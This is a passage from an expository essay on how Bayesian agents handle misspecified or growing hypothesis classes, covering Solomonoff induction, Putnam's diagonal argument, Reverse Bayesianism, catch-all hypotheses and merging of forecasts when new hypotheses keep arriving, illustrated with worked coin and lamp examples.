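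Both methods need enough data. After 54 heads in 100 tosses, the 0.6 model already has 96 per cent of the posterior, but it would produce 54 or fewer heads about 13 per cent of the time, so the result gives little reason to doubt it. The baseline gives that record only half the probability that the two-model class does, because it spreads its probability over so many possibilities. The agent can therefore become confident in a false model well before it has any evidence that the model is false.

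One common test generates artificial data from the model and checks whether the analysis recovers the values used to generate them. An analysis can pass this test even if the model is false, because the artificial data satisfy the model's assumptions. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* reports such a case for horseflies. The estimates were well calibrated by this test, but the inferred trees differed slightly in shape from those the fitted model predicted, which showed that part of the model was wrong.

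A predictive check also detects only the kinds of misfit its statistic measures. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, 100 tosses give 50 heads, exactly what the fair-coin model predicts. Counting the switches between heads and tails exposes the error, because there are 99 and the model predicts about 50. The flexible baseline would miss the alternation too, since it still treats the tosses as independent.

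No check on recorded data can reveal a distinction that the record leaves out. For instance, the coarse model of the procedure would have passed every test on the old trials. Predictive checks can detect that a model is missing if its absence has already made some predictions worse, but not if the model matters only in circumstances the agent hasn't met.

### A class that contains everything

One reply is that the agent should have started with a class so large that nothing is missing. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed including every world model whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many programs, but they can be listed, so each can have a positive weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that this class covers essentially any conceivable natural environment.

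If this worked, expansion would never happen. The theory that burning consumes oxygen would have been on the list from the start as a program with a small weight. When the agent seemed to gain a new concept, evidence would only be raising the weight of a model it already had. Disagreement among the agent's models would still collapse, but by the merging theorem its predictions would converge to the true ones.

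*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) confirms that the averaged forecast of all computable models has this property whenever the true model is computable. An agent that uses this forecast also has a guarantee that doesn't depend on any model being true. Suppose the agent's loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any sequence, its total loss exceeds that of a model with prior weight w by at most −log₂ w bits. A model that starts with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore have a total loss at most ten bits lower than the agent's, however long the sequence.

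Sterkenburg says it is hard to judge whether nature is computable, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that the second guarantee makes the question less pressing, because an agent that predicts almost as well as any program could is predicting as well as we can reasonably expect, whatever the world is like. They add that the guarantee covers only predictions. The known results about whether such an agent chooses good actions still assume realizability.

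The more serious problem is that no program can calculate the averaged forecast, however fast the computer. This follows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 proof that no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Take any forecasting program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and gives a probability for the next digit. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out how to build a sequence that defeats it:

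1. Start with 0.
2. Run the program on the sequence so far.
3. If it gives 1 a probability below one half, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
4. Go back to step 2.

The program never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half, so it does no better than guessing. Yet the sequence follows a fixed rule, and another program could predict it perfectly. The first program must give the complete sequence a probability of zero, because otherwise the probabilities it gives the correct digits would eventually rise above one half.

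The flexible baseline for the coin is a simple example. After n digits, of which k are ones, it gives 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). After the initial 0, this is 1/3, so the next digit is 1. The probability then becomes 1/2, so the next digit is 0, and after that it is 2/5, so the next is 1. The sequence continues to alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The baseline fails to predict this simple pattern, although it can learn any fixed chance of heads.

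If the agent added alternation to its class, just as the other agent added the fair coin, its forecasting method would still be a program, and the same four steps would produce another sequence that it cannot learn. An agent that runs on a computer therefore always has some computable hypothesis left to add. Putnam's argument doesn't show that the missing hypothesis will ever matter in practice, since nature may never produce the sequence that a sophisticated program fails to learn.

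Solomonoff's later followers tried to avoid the argument by relaxing what counts as computable. They used a larger class, whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, even if it never finishes. This class contains a universal member, which gives every other member some weight. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows that the ratio is harder to approximate. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right forecast, but they may get worse before they get better, and nobody can tell how close they are.

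An agent that has to act must eventually stop calculating. If it follows a computable rule for when to stop, the whole procedure is a program, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg also doubts that "approximate the universal method" is useful advice, since any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of programming language and time limit.

Approximation also undermines agreement between agents. Two exact versions of Solomonoff's method, based on different programming languages, almost surely converge to the same predictions. Neth shows that two computable approximations may not, because each can give zero probability to a sequence to which the other gives positive probability. By a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart, at least one of them must then give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement. This could happen even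 while each agent's own world models agree with one another.

### An agent inside its world

Solomonoff's agent observes its world from outside and needs far more computing power than anything in that world has. A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that such an agent may be unable to store even one accurate and detailed model of its surroundings. If so, every model it uses is a simplification, and its hypothesis class must be misspecified.

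An agent's predictions can also change what it is trying to predict. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build something different, so no definite map can be accurate. Agents have the same difficulty predicting one another, since each one's behaviour depends on what it expects the others to do.

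A reflective oracle, a mathematical device, solves this second problem in principle. It answers questions about how programs will behave, including programs that consult the oracle itself, and answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. Suppose a program queries the oracle about which of two actions it will take, then takes the other one. The oracle can give each answer half the time, so the program takes each action half the time, matching the oracle's probabilities.

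Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to build a class of strategies for interacting agents. The class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents that reason about the class, so each agent can give the others' true behaviour a positive weight. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the approach to agents that model entire universes, including themselves. They show that the class can contain the true universe, which restores the convergence of predictions.

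These results refute the idea that an agent can never have a true model of a world that contains it. They don't solve the problem of the world's size, because the agents in both constructions need unlimited computation. Wyeth and colleagues show only that a program can approximate these agents' strategies, with no way to compute how close the approximation is. An agent that stops after a finite time therefore faces the same difficulty as one that approximates Solomonoff's method.

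Demski and Garrabrant describe one way a small agent could still have the truth in its hypothesis class. It might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. The agent then couldn't use Bayes' rule to score the true model properly, because it wouldn't know what probabilities the model gives to its observations. Calculation alone could restore disagreement for such an agent, because two models that seemed to agree about a future event might turn out to conflict once the agent worked out what each implies.

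## How much belief a new hypothesis should receive

The agent that added the fair coin to its list gave the new model the same prior weight as each of the old ones, but it had no particular reason to, and Bayes' rule couldn't provide one. The weights on the old models already sum to 1, which leaves none for a new model, as Romanovskiy (2022) points out in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*. The agent needs some other rule for moving weight to the new model. That rule determines how much weight the new model gets and whether an old model that the evidence had discredited can regain weight.

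### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Let P be the agent's probabilities before it becomes aware of something new, and P⁺ its probabilities afterwards. For any two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other and had positive probability,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Ordinary Bayesian learning eliminates possibilities and redistributes their probability among the rest, in proportion to the probability each already had. Reverse Bayesianism does the opposite, reducing the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same proportion to make room for new ones.

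Mahtani uses an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley, who defends a version of the rule. Someone gives cold rain a probability of 0.4 and cold snow 0.1, then realises that it might be misty instead. Whatever probability mist receives, cold rain must remain four times as likely as cold snow. If she thinks of humidity instead, each old possibility splits in two, and the probabilities of the two versions of cold, cloudy weather sum to its original 0.2. The rule cannot cover both a possibility and its negation, because their probabilities sum to 1, so a fixed ratio would fix both and leave no probability for mist.

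The argument for the rule, which Steele and Stefánsson trace through its defenders' writings, has four steps:

1. An agent should change only the beliefs that a learning experience affects. Bayes' rule works this way, since an agent that learns E becomes certain of E but keeps all its probabilities conditional on E.
2. Thinking of a new possibility is no evidence about which of the old ones is true, supposing that one of them is.
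3. On that supposition, the agent's new probabilities should therefore equal its old ones.
4. Making the supposition divides the probabilities of any two old possibilities by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change.

Karni and Vierø reach the same result through choices, by assuming that people's preferences among bets, conditional on the old possibilities, stay the same as awareness grows. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, mentions an experiment that failed to reject a main assumption of Karni and Vierø's theory, that growing awareness leaves attitudes to risk unchanged. But the participants discovered only extra outcomes in some lotteries, which is a mild kind of discovery.

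Critics mostly attack the second step. The fourth step also depends on an unstated assumption that the new hypothesis doesn't overlap with any of the old possibilities.

### What fixed ratios do to disagreement

The agent in the coin example had 96 per cent of its belief in the 0.6 model and 4 per cent in the 0.4 model when it added the fair-coin model. Suppose it gives the new model half of its belief. Under Reverse Bayesianism, the old models drop to 48 and 2 per cent, and the odds between them stay at 24 to 1.

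The effect on disagreement depends on the newcomer's share, s, and its forecast, r. If the old models had an average forecast of m and a variance of V, the new variance is

(1 − s)V + s(1 − s)(r − m)².

Only the first term reflects the old models' disagreement with one another, and it shrinks as the new model's share grows. All the renewed disagreement comes from the second term, which depends on how far the new model's forecast is from the old average. In the example, V is 0.0015 and m is 0.592. The two terms are 0.0008 and 0.0021, so the variance roughly doubles. If the new model also forecast 0.592, the variance would halve.

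Reverse Bayesianism does not specify s. An agent that gave the fair coin a thousandth of its belief would still obey the rule, but the disagreement among its world models would hardly change.

A discredited model can regain influence in one way while every ratio stays fixed. Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent, with β at 0.95, consults only the top models that together hold more than 95 per cent of the weight, which at first means the 0.6 model alone. If a new model took 2 per cent, the 0.6 model would fall to 94.1 per cent, and the agent would also have to consult the 0.4 model, which would still outrank the new model at 3.9 per cent. A new model with half the weight wouldn't have this effect, because it and the 0.6 model would together hold 98 per cent.

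### Counterexamples

Steele and Stefánsson argue that a new idea can favour one old possibility over another. Physicists in the nineteenth century had never thought of special relativity, but they could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Once they learned of Einstein's theory and accepted it, they became more confident that the measured speed doesn't depend on the observer's motion. Because they both learned of the theory and accepted it, the example doesn't clearly show the effect of awareness alone.

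In a more everyday case, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which hadn't occurred to him, and he begins to doubt the affair.

Suppose, for example, that he had put the probability of an affair at 5 per cent and of mere friendship at 95 per cent. He thought such an evening had a probability of 0.2 if there was an affair and 0.001 if there wasn't, so seeing it raised the probability of an affair to 91 per cent. He now estimates that friends would have a 5 per cent chance of planning a party, which would also give such an evening a probability of 0.2. The probability of what he saw, given friendship, rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, and the probability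 of an affair drops to 49 per cent. He has made no new observation, but he has realised that friendship explains the evening better than he had thought, and this moves the odds of an affair from about ten to one to nearly even.

Defenders of Reverse Bayesianism could say that the propositions have changed. On this view, "the speed of light is the same for every observer" means something different once relativity is available, so the ratios between the probabilities of the old propositions haven't changed. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc. Mahtani adds that if every gain in awareness produces a new set of propositions, the rule no longer constrains anything.

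Another defence is that the filmgoer in the example of the simple-minded cinema owner perhaps should have expected a thriller all along, and is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she lacked a necessary step in the inference, because she hadn't considered that a film's language could make it difficult.

A defender of Reverse Bayesianism might also split each case into two stages, in which awareness first grows without changing the ratios and a separate piece of learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens at the second stage for anyone to learn from. But the split does fit the numbers in the party example, where the man's original odds of 5 to 95 never change and his beliefs shift only because he scores his old evidence again. Reverse Bayesianism can therefore still hold there as a rule about beliefs before any evidence, but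 it fails as a rule about his current beliefs, and an agent's present disagreement depends on its current beliefs.

A world model's ability to recover in this way depends on how completely it is specified. The 0.4 model gives 54 heads in 100 tosses the same probability whatever other hypotheses the agent thinks of, so rescoring the record changes nothing. "They are only friends" gives no definite probability to any observation until someone works out what friends might be doing. Rescoring can help old hypotheses regain probability relative to one another if they are loose enough to include versions that nobody has examined.

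### When the newcomer overlaps with old possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity, which keeps only the third step of the argument. Under this rule, the agent's probabilities stay fixed conditional on the truth being among the possibilities it already knew of. Suppose the filmgoer thinks a German film twice as likely as a French one. She then thinks of dramas, gives them a probability of 0.4 and believes that all the cinema's dramas are French. Among thrillers and comedies, German remains twice as likely as French, but the overall probabilities are now 0.6 for French and 0.4 for German. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the weaker rule holds for expansion. They reject it for refinement, because there it would keep every old probability fixed, and the cinema's owner is again a counterexample.

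Mahtani's objection is broader, because it applies to any rule that uses only the old probabilities. The guest who hears singing in the shower gives the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. As far as she knows, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. When she thinks of a second tenant, she cannot keep the ratios between all three probabilities unless she gives the second tenant zero. It seems natural for her to keep the landlord and Bob equal, perhaps at 0.4 each, and raise "a tenant is singing" to 0.6.

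In another case, someone about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so he gives heads, tails and lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then he realises that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should obviously stay at 0.5, and only the probability of a lion should fall. The two cases have the same initial probabilities and the same logical structure, but they require opposite treatment.

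Mahtani also tests an amended rule by Steele and Stefánsson, which preserves the ratio between two old possibilities only if the new one is irrelevant to comparing them. A new possibility that excludes both old ones counts as irrelevant. The amended rule gives the right answer in the shower case, but in the coin case it requires heads and lion to stay equally likely, which would make tails more likely than heads merely because some coins show Stonehenge. Mahtani concludes that the difference between the cases must come from attitudes the person already had to the unconsidered possibility.

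For an agent with explicit models, the coin corresponds to a new variant of one old model that takes weight only from that model. If a variant of the 0.6 model takes half of that model's 96 per cent, the weights become 48, 48 and 4. The odds of the 0.6 model over the discredited 0.4 model fall from 24:1 to 12:1, but the 0.4 model's weight is still 4 per cent. The disagreement among the agent's models barely changes unless the variant's predictions differ much from those of the 0.6 model.

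### New ideas that arrive with evidence

People often learn a concept and some evidence together, as the patient did with the two variants of disease C. Under Piermont's extended Bayesianism, two old possibilities keep the same probability ratio if the evidence excludes no part of either. If it excludes part of just one, the ratio can shift only in favour of the other. Reverse Bayesianism, as it applies to refinement, is the special case in which the evidence excludes nothing.

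A discredited model can regain more weight this way. After the lamp showed green ten times, the odds on model A over model B were 58 to 1. Suppose the agent then discovers that A covers two possible mechanisms, which predict the same colours, and learns at the same time that this machine doesn't contain one of them. If the excluded mechanism accounted for nine-tenths of A's weight, the odds drop to 5.8 to 1 and the variance between the models rises from 0.0015 to 0.011, half its value before the first press. If it accounted for only a tenth, the odds drop to 52 to 1. Piermont's rule allows either result, because the agent had no earlier opinion about how A's weight was divided.

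Piermont also doubts that new concepts are ever completely free of information. Suppose a card player believes that he and his opponent both know the rules, and that his opponent's moves make no sense under them. He concludes that his opponent is irrational. He then discovers that the game has two variants. Even without learning the rules of either, he can reasonably suspect that his opponent is playing the other one well. An example like this counts against the second step of the argument for Reverse Bayesianism, because the mere existence of the variant bears on whether the opponent is rational, a question the player had already considered.

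Piermont proves that if an agent goes through several such changes and never learns something its previous beliefs ruled out, a single probability function over the final, finest possibilities can reproduce its beliefs at every stage. An observer looking back could describe the agent as an ordinary Bayesian that had been reporting coarse opinions. The agent couldn't have used that function at the earlier stages, because it lacked the concepts to state it.

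### What the arguments for Bayes' rule imply

Philosophers have produced several arguments that a rational agent must update by Bayes' rule when it gains evidence. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, works out what six of these arguments imply when the agent gains awareness instead, and finds that they support three different norms.

Two of the arguments compare plans for updating by their expected results, which are practical in one argument and epistemic, such as accuracy, in the other. To calculate an expectation, the agent needs a probability for each thing it might learn, but it cannot list ideas it has not yet had. These arguments therefore place no limit on the new beliefs, a norm Pettigrew calls Anything Goes.

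Another pair of arguments rules out plans that are certain to do worse than some alternative, such as plans that lead the agent to accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Under these arguments, the agent's present probabilities must be a weighted average of those it plans to have later. Pettigrew calls this the Weak Reflection Principle and thinks it constrains the agent very little. For example, an agent could plan to jump from 0.5 to 0.9 after one discovery, as long as it also planned to drop to 0.1 after another.

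The last two arguments use the agent's old probabilities to judge the new ones directly. When the agent only splits old possibilities into finer ones, the old probabilities are best by their own standard, so the agent should keep them. This norm, Conservatism, implies Reverse Bayesianism for refinement. When the agent discovers a possibility outside its old list, its old probabilities no longer cover every case, so it cannot calculate the expectation needed to judge the new ones, and the arguments again place no constraint on them.

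Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and assign a probability of one third each to Jan being liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks you may reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, because you would have done so had you known of them from the start. "Liberal" is then twice as likely as "conservative", although you first considered them equally likely.

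On Pettigrew's account, an agent's old probabilities constrain it only while it still sees the world through them. A new idea can make the agent step back from its opinions on a topic and realise that it would have started with different probabilities had it known of the idea. It may then choose new starting probabilities and update them on all its evidence. The effect is usually local. Thinking of a new label for someone's politics, for example, gives the agent no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos remain in the wild. But a sceptical hypothesis, such as the idea that the external world is an illusion, can make it reconsider almost all its opinions.

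This restores less disagreement when the old evidence is strong. Suppose the lamp's agent discovers that model B has two versions and decides that it should have counted them separately. B's starting odds double, so after the ten greens A leads by 29 to 1 instead of 58 to 1, and B's weight rises from 1.7 to 3.4 per cent. Two more greens would more than cancel the change. The agent would have to find about 58 versions of B to make the weights of A and B equal again.

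Pettigrew also describes a betting argument, which he attributes to Abner Shimony, against giving the new hypothesis zero probability. Someone who assigns a probability of one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative will pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if Jan is a liberal, and the same for each of the other two. She breaks even if one of the three is right and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist. Once she has thought of leftists, she can see that her bets together might lose money and can never make any. This is a reason to move some probability away from the three original hypotheses, but it doesn't determine how much.

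### Holding something back

An agent can reserve some weight at the start for a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of its models is true. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, the agent gives it some of the catch-all's weight and leaves the weights of the old models unchanged.

Suppose the coin's agent assigns 86.4 per cent of its belief to the 0.6 model, 3.6 per cent to the 0.4 model and 10 per cent to the catch-all. If the fair-coin model receives half of the catch-all's share, the variance among the explicit models' predictions rises only from 0.0015 to 0.0019. The catch-all's share limits how much belief a new model can receive at first, and it shrinks with each addition. If each new model receives half of what is left, 0.3 per cent remains after five additions.

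A small initial share matters less if the agent then scores the new hypothesis on old data. Suppose the agent returns to a prior with 45 per cent on each old model, moves 5 percentage points from the catch-all to the fair coin, and applies the whole earlier record of 208 heads in 400 tosses. The fair coin then holds 94 per cent of the weight on the explicit models, so the agent has nearly reached agreement again, this time on a better model.

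Many philosophers nevertheless regard the catch-all as defective, because nobody knows what it contains. Wesley Salmon, whom de Canson quotes, wrote of its "utter intractability". To apply Bayes' rule, the agent has to give the catch-all both a prior and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if every current model is false. That likelihood is an average over hypotheses that nobody has formulated.

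The likelihood the agent assigns to the catch-all can greatly affect how much belief the catch-all receives. Suppose the agent starts with 10 per cent on the catch-all and sees the same 208 heads. If it assumes that every chance of heads is equally likely under the catch-all, the catch-all rises to 72 per cent. If it assumes that an unknown hypothesis would probably make the coin fair, the catch-all rises to 97 per cent. If it gives the catch-all the average likelihood of its explicit models, the catch-all stays at 10 per cent and the agent gets no warning.

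In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) include a catch-all hypothesis without giving it a definite probability. A new theory comes out of the catch-all, leaving a smaller one, and the probability ratios among the old theories stay fixed. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this scheme loses the usual guarantee of merging with the truth. Romanovskiy prefers the scheme to the other proposals because it gives the catch-all neither a definite prior nor a definite likelihood, but finds no good argument that an agent must always include a catch-all.

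De Canson defends the catch-all and orthodox Bayesianism, in which the full space of possibilities never changes. People can have evidence about a catch-all in science, just as they can about the wrapped book. A physicist who knows how many successful theories were later abandoned has reason to expect that nobody has yet formulated the true theory. Ordinary hypotheses can also be as obscure as the catch-all. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands them no better than the catch-all "something else".

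She also argues that orthodox Bayesians need catch-alls whether or not anyone's awareness grows. Anyone who assigns a probability to rain also assigns one to no rain, and anyone who assigns probabilities to a novel and to a book of poems also assigns one to neither. If such propositions were defective, the problem would affect Bayesian reasoning in general. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent may think in terms of "something else", but not that rationality requires it to.

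De Canson's examples make a good case that people can have reasons for a prior on the catch-all, and sometimes for a rough view of how evidence bears on it. But a hypothesis has to make a forecast before its predictions can disagree with another's. A catch-all with a weight but no forecast adds to model uncertainty but can't be included in either measure of disagreement. For example, an agent might think there is a 30 per cent chance that all its models are wrong, even though their forecasts for tomorrow agree.

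### An agent that picks one prior

Schipper shows that an agent slightly unsure of its own probabilities can appear to violate Reverse Bayesianism while following it at every step. The agent's second-order belief assigns a probability to each of several candidate priors, and the agent acts on the most probable one. Pietro Ortoleva had proposed a similar procedure for agents that meet very surprising evidence.

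Suppose the agent is considering whether a claim p is true. It gives a second-order probability of 0.9 to a prior on which p and not-p are equally likely, and 0.1 to a rival on which p has a probability of 2/3. It therefore acts on even odds. Then it becomes aware of another claim, q, and each prior has to extend to four possibilities: p with q, p without q, q without p, and neither.

Reverse Bayesianism fixes the total probabilities of p and not-p but doesn't determine how each total is divided. In Schipper's example, the favoured prior has ten possible extensions, all of which keep p at one half. One gives q a probability of zero, another gives it one half, and so on up to 0.9. The agent's belief in the favoured prior is 0.9, which it spreads evenly over the ten extensions, so each gets 0.09. The rival prior has a single extension, with probabilities of 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which keeps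 p at 2/3 and gets the rival's full 0.1. This extension is now the most probable candidate, so the agent switches to it, and its odds on p go from even to 2 to 1.

More confidence in the favoured prior wouldn't necessarily prevent the switch. If that prior had a probability of 0.99 and a hundred equally weighted extensions, each would get 0.0099, still less than the rival's 0.01. Schipper thinks such a switch may suit transformative experiences, which give people reason to doubt the basis of their earlier opinions. But in the example, the switch depends entirely on how many extensions the agent counts. If the rival also had two extensions, with 0.05 each, the agent would stay with a version of its original prior.

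An agent that averages over the candidates sees no reversal. Its probability for p is 0.517 before and after, and the variance between the candidates' forecasts of p stays at 0.0025. The variance between their forecasts of q, which the agent couldn't have asked about before, is 0.062.

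## Whether beliefs settle again when new hypotheses keep arriving

Scientists keep proposing new hypotheses, and each one can start a disagreement among an agent's models. Whether the agent's beliefs ever settle depends on how many hypotheses arrive, how much weight the agent gives each one, and whether evidence gathered before a hypothesis was proposed counts in its favour.

Sterkenburg and de Heide consider an agent that acquires the true hypothesis at some point but doesn't know it is true, so it keeps accepting new ones. They ask whether weak merging then occurs, meaning that the agent's forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives strong merging, which covers all future events, however distant.

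### Three open-minded agents

Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine an inspector who tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. She orders five dishes, and all test positive. This result has a probability of one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and one in 3,125 for a careless one, so if she began with equal priors, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the result was very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so she thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always show a positive.

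Wenmackers and Romeijn describe three agents that could add this hypothesis. The vocal agent writes the catch-all's indefinite prior and likelihood as symbols. When it gives a new hypothesis part of that prior, it works out how probable the new hypothesis makes the old evidence. Most of its results contain these symbols, but they cancel out of the ratio between the probabilities of any two explicit hypotheses. With equal priors, contaminated strips end up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

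The silent agent assigns no probability to the catch-all. All its probabilities are conditional on the truth being among its current hypotheses. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent chooses its present weight, p, and multiplies every other weight by 1 − p. The old evidence does not constrain p. In a retroactive variant, the agent chooses a prior for the new hypothesis and calculates p from the old evidence, but Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that this is no stricter. Unless the new hypothesis rules out the old evidence, the agent can get any p it likes by choosing a suitable prior.

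Wenmackers and Romeijn favour a hybrid agent that behaves like the silent agent between discoveries. When a new hypothesis arrives, the hybrid agent takes a prior for it from the catch-all, scores it on all the old evidence and rescales the other weights. Sterkenburg and de Heide give this agent's catch-all a definite prior, because it is unclear how an indefinite one could limit the priors given to new hypotheses.

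The inspector's change of mind involves very little disagreement. With equal priors, the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated immediately gets 99.97 per cent of the weight, and the variance between the hypotheses' predictions for the next test is only 0.0002. If she had given the new hypothesis a prior of one in a thousand, it would have got 86 per cent, and the variance would have been 0.076. When a new hypothesis fits the old evidence far better than the existing ones, the agent can go from one near-certainty to another without a period of doubt in between.

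### When the newcomers stop

If only finitely many hypotheses ever arrive, each of these agents merges with the truth once someone has formulated it. After the last arrival, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed class that contains the truth, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives strong merging. The agent doesn't need to know which arrival was the last.

Sterkenburg and de Heide don't want to rely on this, because people who have found the true hypothesis have no way of knowing they can stop looking. They accept that scientists usually look for new hypotheses only when the current ones fit badly. But a rule for when to look would have to balance the risk of keeping a poor hypothesis against the risk of admitting a false one, and they leave designing such a rule for later work.

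### False newcomers without end

Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent already has the correct hypothesis. From time to time, someone proposes a new hypothesis that the next toss is certain to be tails. The silent agent can give each new hypothesis more than a tenth of its belief. If it does, its forecast of tails exceeds the true value of 0.1 by a fixed margin every time one arrives, so the forecast never converges.

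If each new hypothesis receives 15 per cent of the probability and the true hypothesis has the rest, the forecast probability of tails jumps to 0.235 and the variance between the predictions to 0.10. Nine times in ten, the next toss is heads, which refutes the new hypothesis and ends the disagreement. Disagreement therefore returns to the same level each time a new hypothesis arrives, but only because the agent keeps giving substantial probability to false hypotheses.

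The obvious remedy, giving new hypotheses small priors and letting the old evidence determine their weights, can fail because people propose hypotheses after seeing the data. A hypothesis can then overfit, meaning that it matches accidental details of the record. In the extreme case, it gives the exact sequence of past coin tosses a probability of 1. The true hypothesis gives a typical sequence of ten tosses, with nine heads and one tail, a probability of only 0.039. Sterkenburg and de Heide calculate that a prior of 1/200 is then enough to give the overfitted hypothesis more than a tenth of the posterior. After 100 tosses, a prior of about one in 10¹⁵ would be enough.

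By contrast, a new hypothesis that fits the old evidence only a third as well as the agent's existing hypotheses needs a prior above one quarter to reach the same posterior. Scoring new hypotheses on old evidence therefore lowers the posteriors of those that fit it badly, but also raises those of any that fit it too well.

### Why a cap on priors fails

The hybrid agent seems better protected, because its new hypotheses share a limited prior. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives the fair-coin hypothesis 90 per cent of its prior and keeps 10 per cent in reserve. The first new hypothesis gets half of the reserve, the next gets half of what is left, and so on, so together they never get more than 10 per cent.

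After six tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis that gives the sequence so far a probability of 1 and forecasts heads next with probability 0.9. The fair-coin hypothesis gives the same sequence a probability of 1/64. The newcomer's weight is therefore

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9/64) = 0.78,

and the agent's forecast of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.81.

Later newcomers have smaller priors, but a longer wait before they arrive can offset this. Each additional toss halves the probability that the fair-coin hypothesis gives to the record, which offsets one halving of the prior. In the simplest version of Sterkenburg and de Heide's construction, the ith newcomer must arrive more than 1 + i − log₂ τ tosses after the previous one, where τ is the initial reserve. With a reserve of 10 per cent, the wait must be at least 15 tosses for the tenth newcomer and 105 for the hundredth. With waits this long, the agent's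 forecast is wrong by at least a fixed margin infinitely often, however the coin lands.

These errors can occur with little disagreement. When the first newcomer arrives after six tosses, the variance between the two hypotheses' predictions is 0.027. If it had arrived after twenty tosses, it would have taken 99.998 per cent of the weight. The variance would then have been only 0.000003, and the agent would have forecast heads with probability 0.9.

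The true hypothesis keeps at least 90 per cent of the prior throughout, but that is not enough for the merging theorem to apply, because the theorem concerns a single probability function chosen before the data. This agent's list of hypotheses depends on the data, since different tosses would have led people to propose different new hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide therefore multiply together the forecasts that the agent actually made for each toss. The result is the probability that the agent in effect assigned to the whole record, which they call the completed agent measure.

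A new hypothesis that overfits past data contributed nothing to the agent's forecasts before it arrived, so its perfect score on the past comes from predictions the agent never made. On some sequences, each arrival at least halves the ratio of the completed measure to the probability under the true hypothesis. As arrivals continue, this ratio falls below every fixed positive fraction, so the agent no longer holds a grain of the truth.

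### Two repairs

Sterkenburg and de Heide's first repair limits the weight that newcomers receive on arrival, after any scoring on old evidence. All newcomers together draw on a finite reservoir of posterior weight, d, and no single one may receive more than a fixed share c, which is below 1. A newcomer with a share of p multiplies the weight of every existing hypothesis by 1 − p. However many newcomers arrive, the product of these factors is at least

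exp(−d / (1 − c)).

With a reservoir of 0.5 and a maximum share of 0.25, this is 0.51, so new hypotheses can never reduce the true hypothesis's weight by more than about half. Sterkenburg and de Heide regard the reservoir as mainly a technical device because it lacks the natural interpretation that the catch-all gives to a reserve of prior probability.

They prefer a repair that keeps the hybrid agent's limited prior but changes how it scores new hypotheses. Their "forward-looking" agent treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent itself did. The old evidence then favours neither the agent nor the new hypothesis, so the hypothesis arrives with a weight equal to its prior. In the fair-coin example, the first new hypothesis would receive 5.3 per cent of the weight instead of 78 per cent. The product of the factors 1 − p now cannot fall below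 one minus the initial reserve, or 0.9 in this example.

This rule comes from online learning, where a program combines the forecasts of several "experts" without assuming that any of them is right. Some experts, called specialists, forecast only on certain occasions. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, apply their methods to specialists. Sterkenburg and de Heide borrow a trick from that paper, which is to treat a specialist that makes no forecast as if it had made the program's own combined forecast.

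The absent specialist is credited with the combined forecast, which is itself an average that includes that specialist. Mourtada and Maillard (2017) explain in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* that only one forecast satisfies this condition, the weighted average of the specialists that are present. Suppose two specialists with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 forecast rain with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and a third, with a weight of 0.2, is absent. The weighted average of the two forecasts is 0.675, and crediting the absent specialist with 0.675 leaves it unchanged. A hypothesis that nobody has formulated yet works like a specialist that has been absent from the start.

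### What the theorems cover

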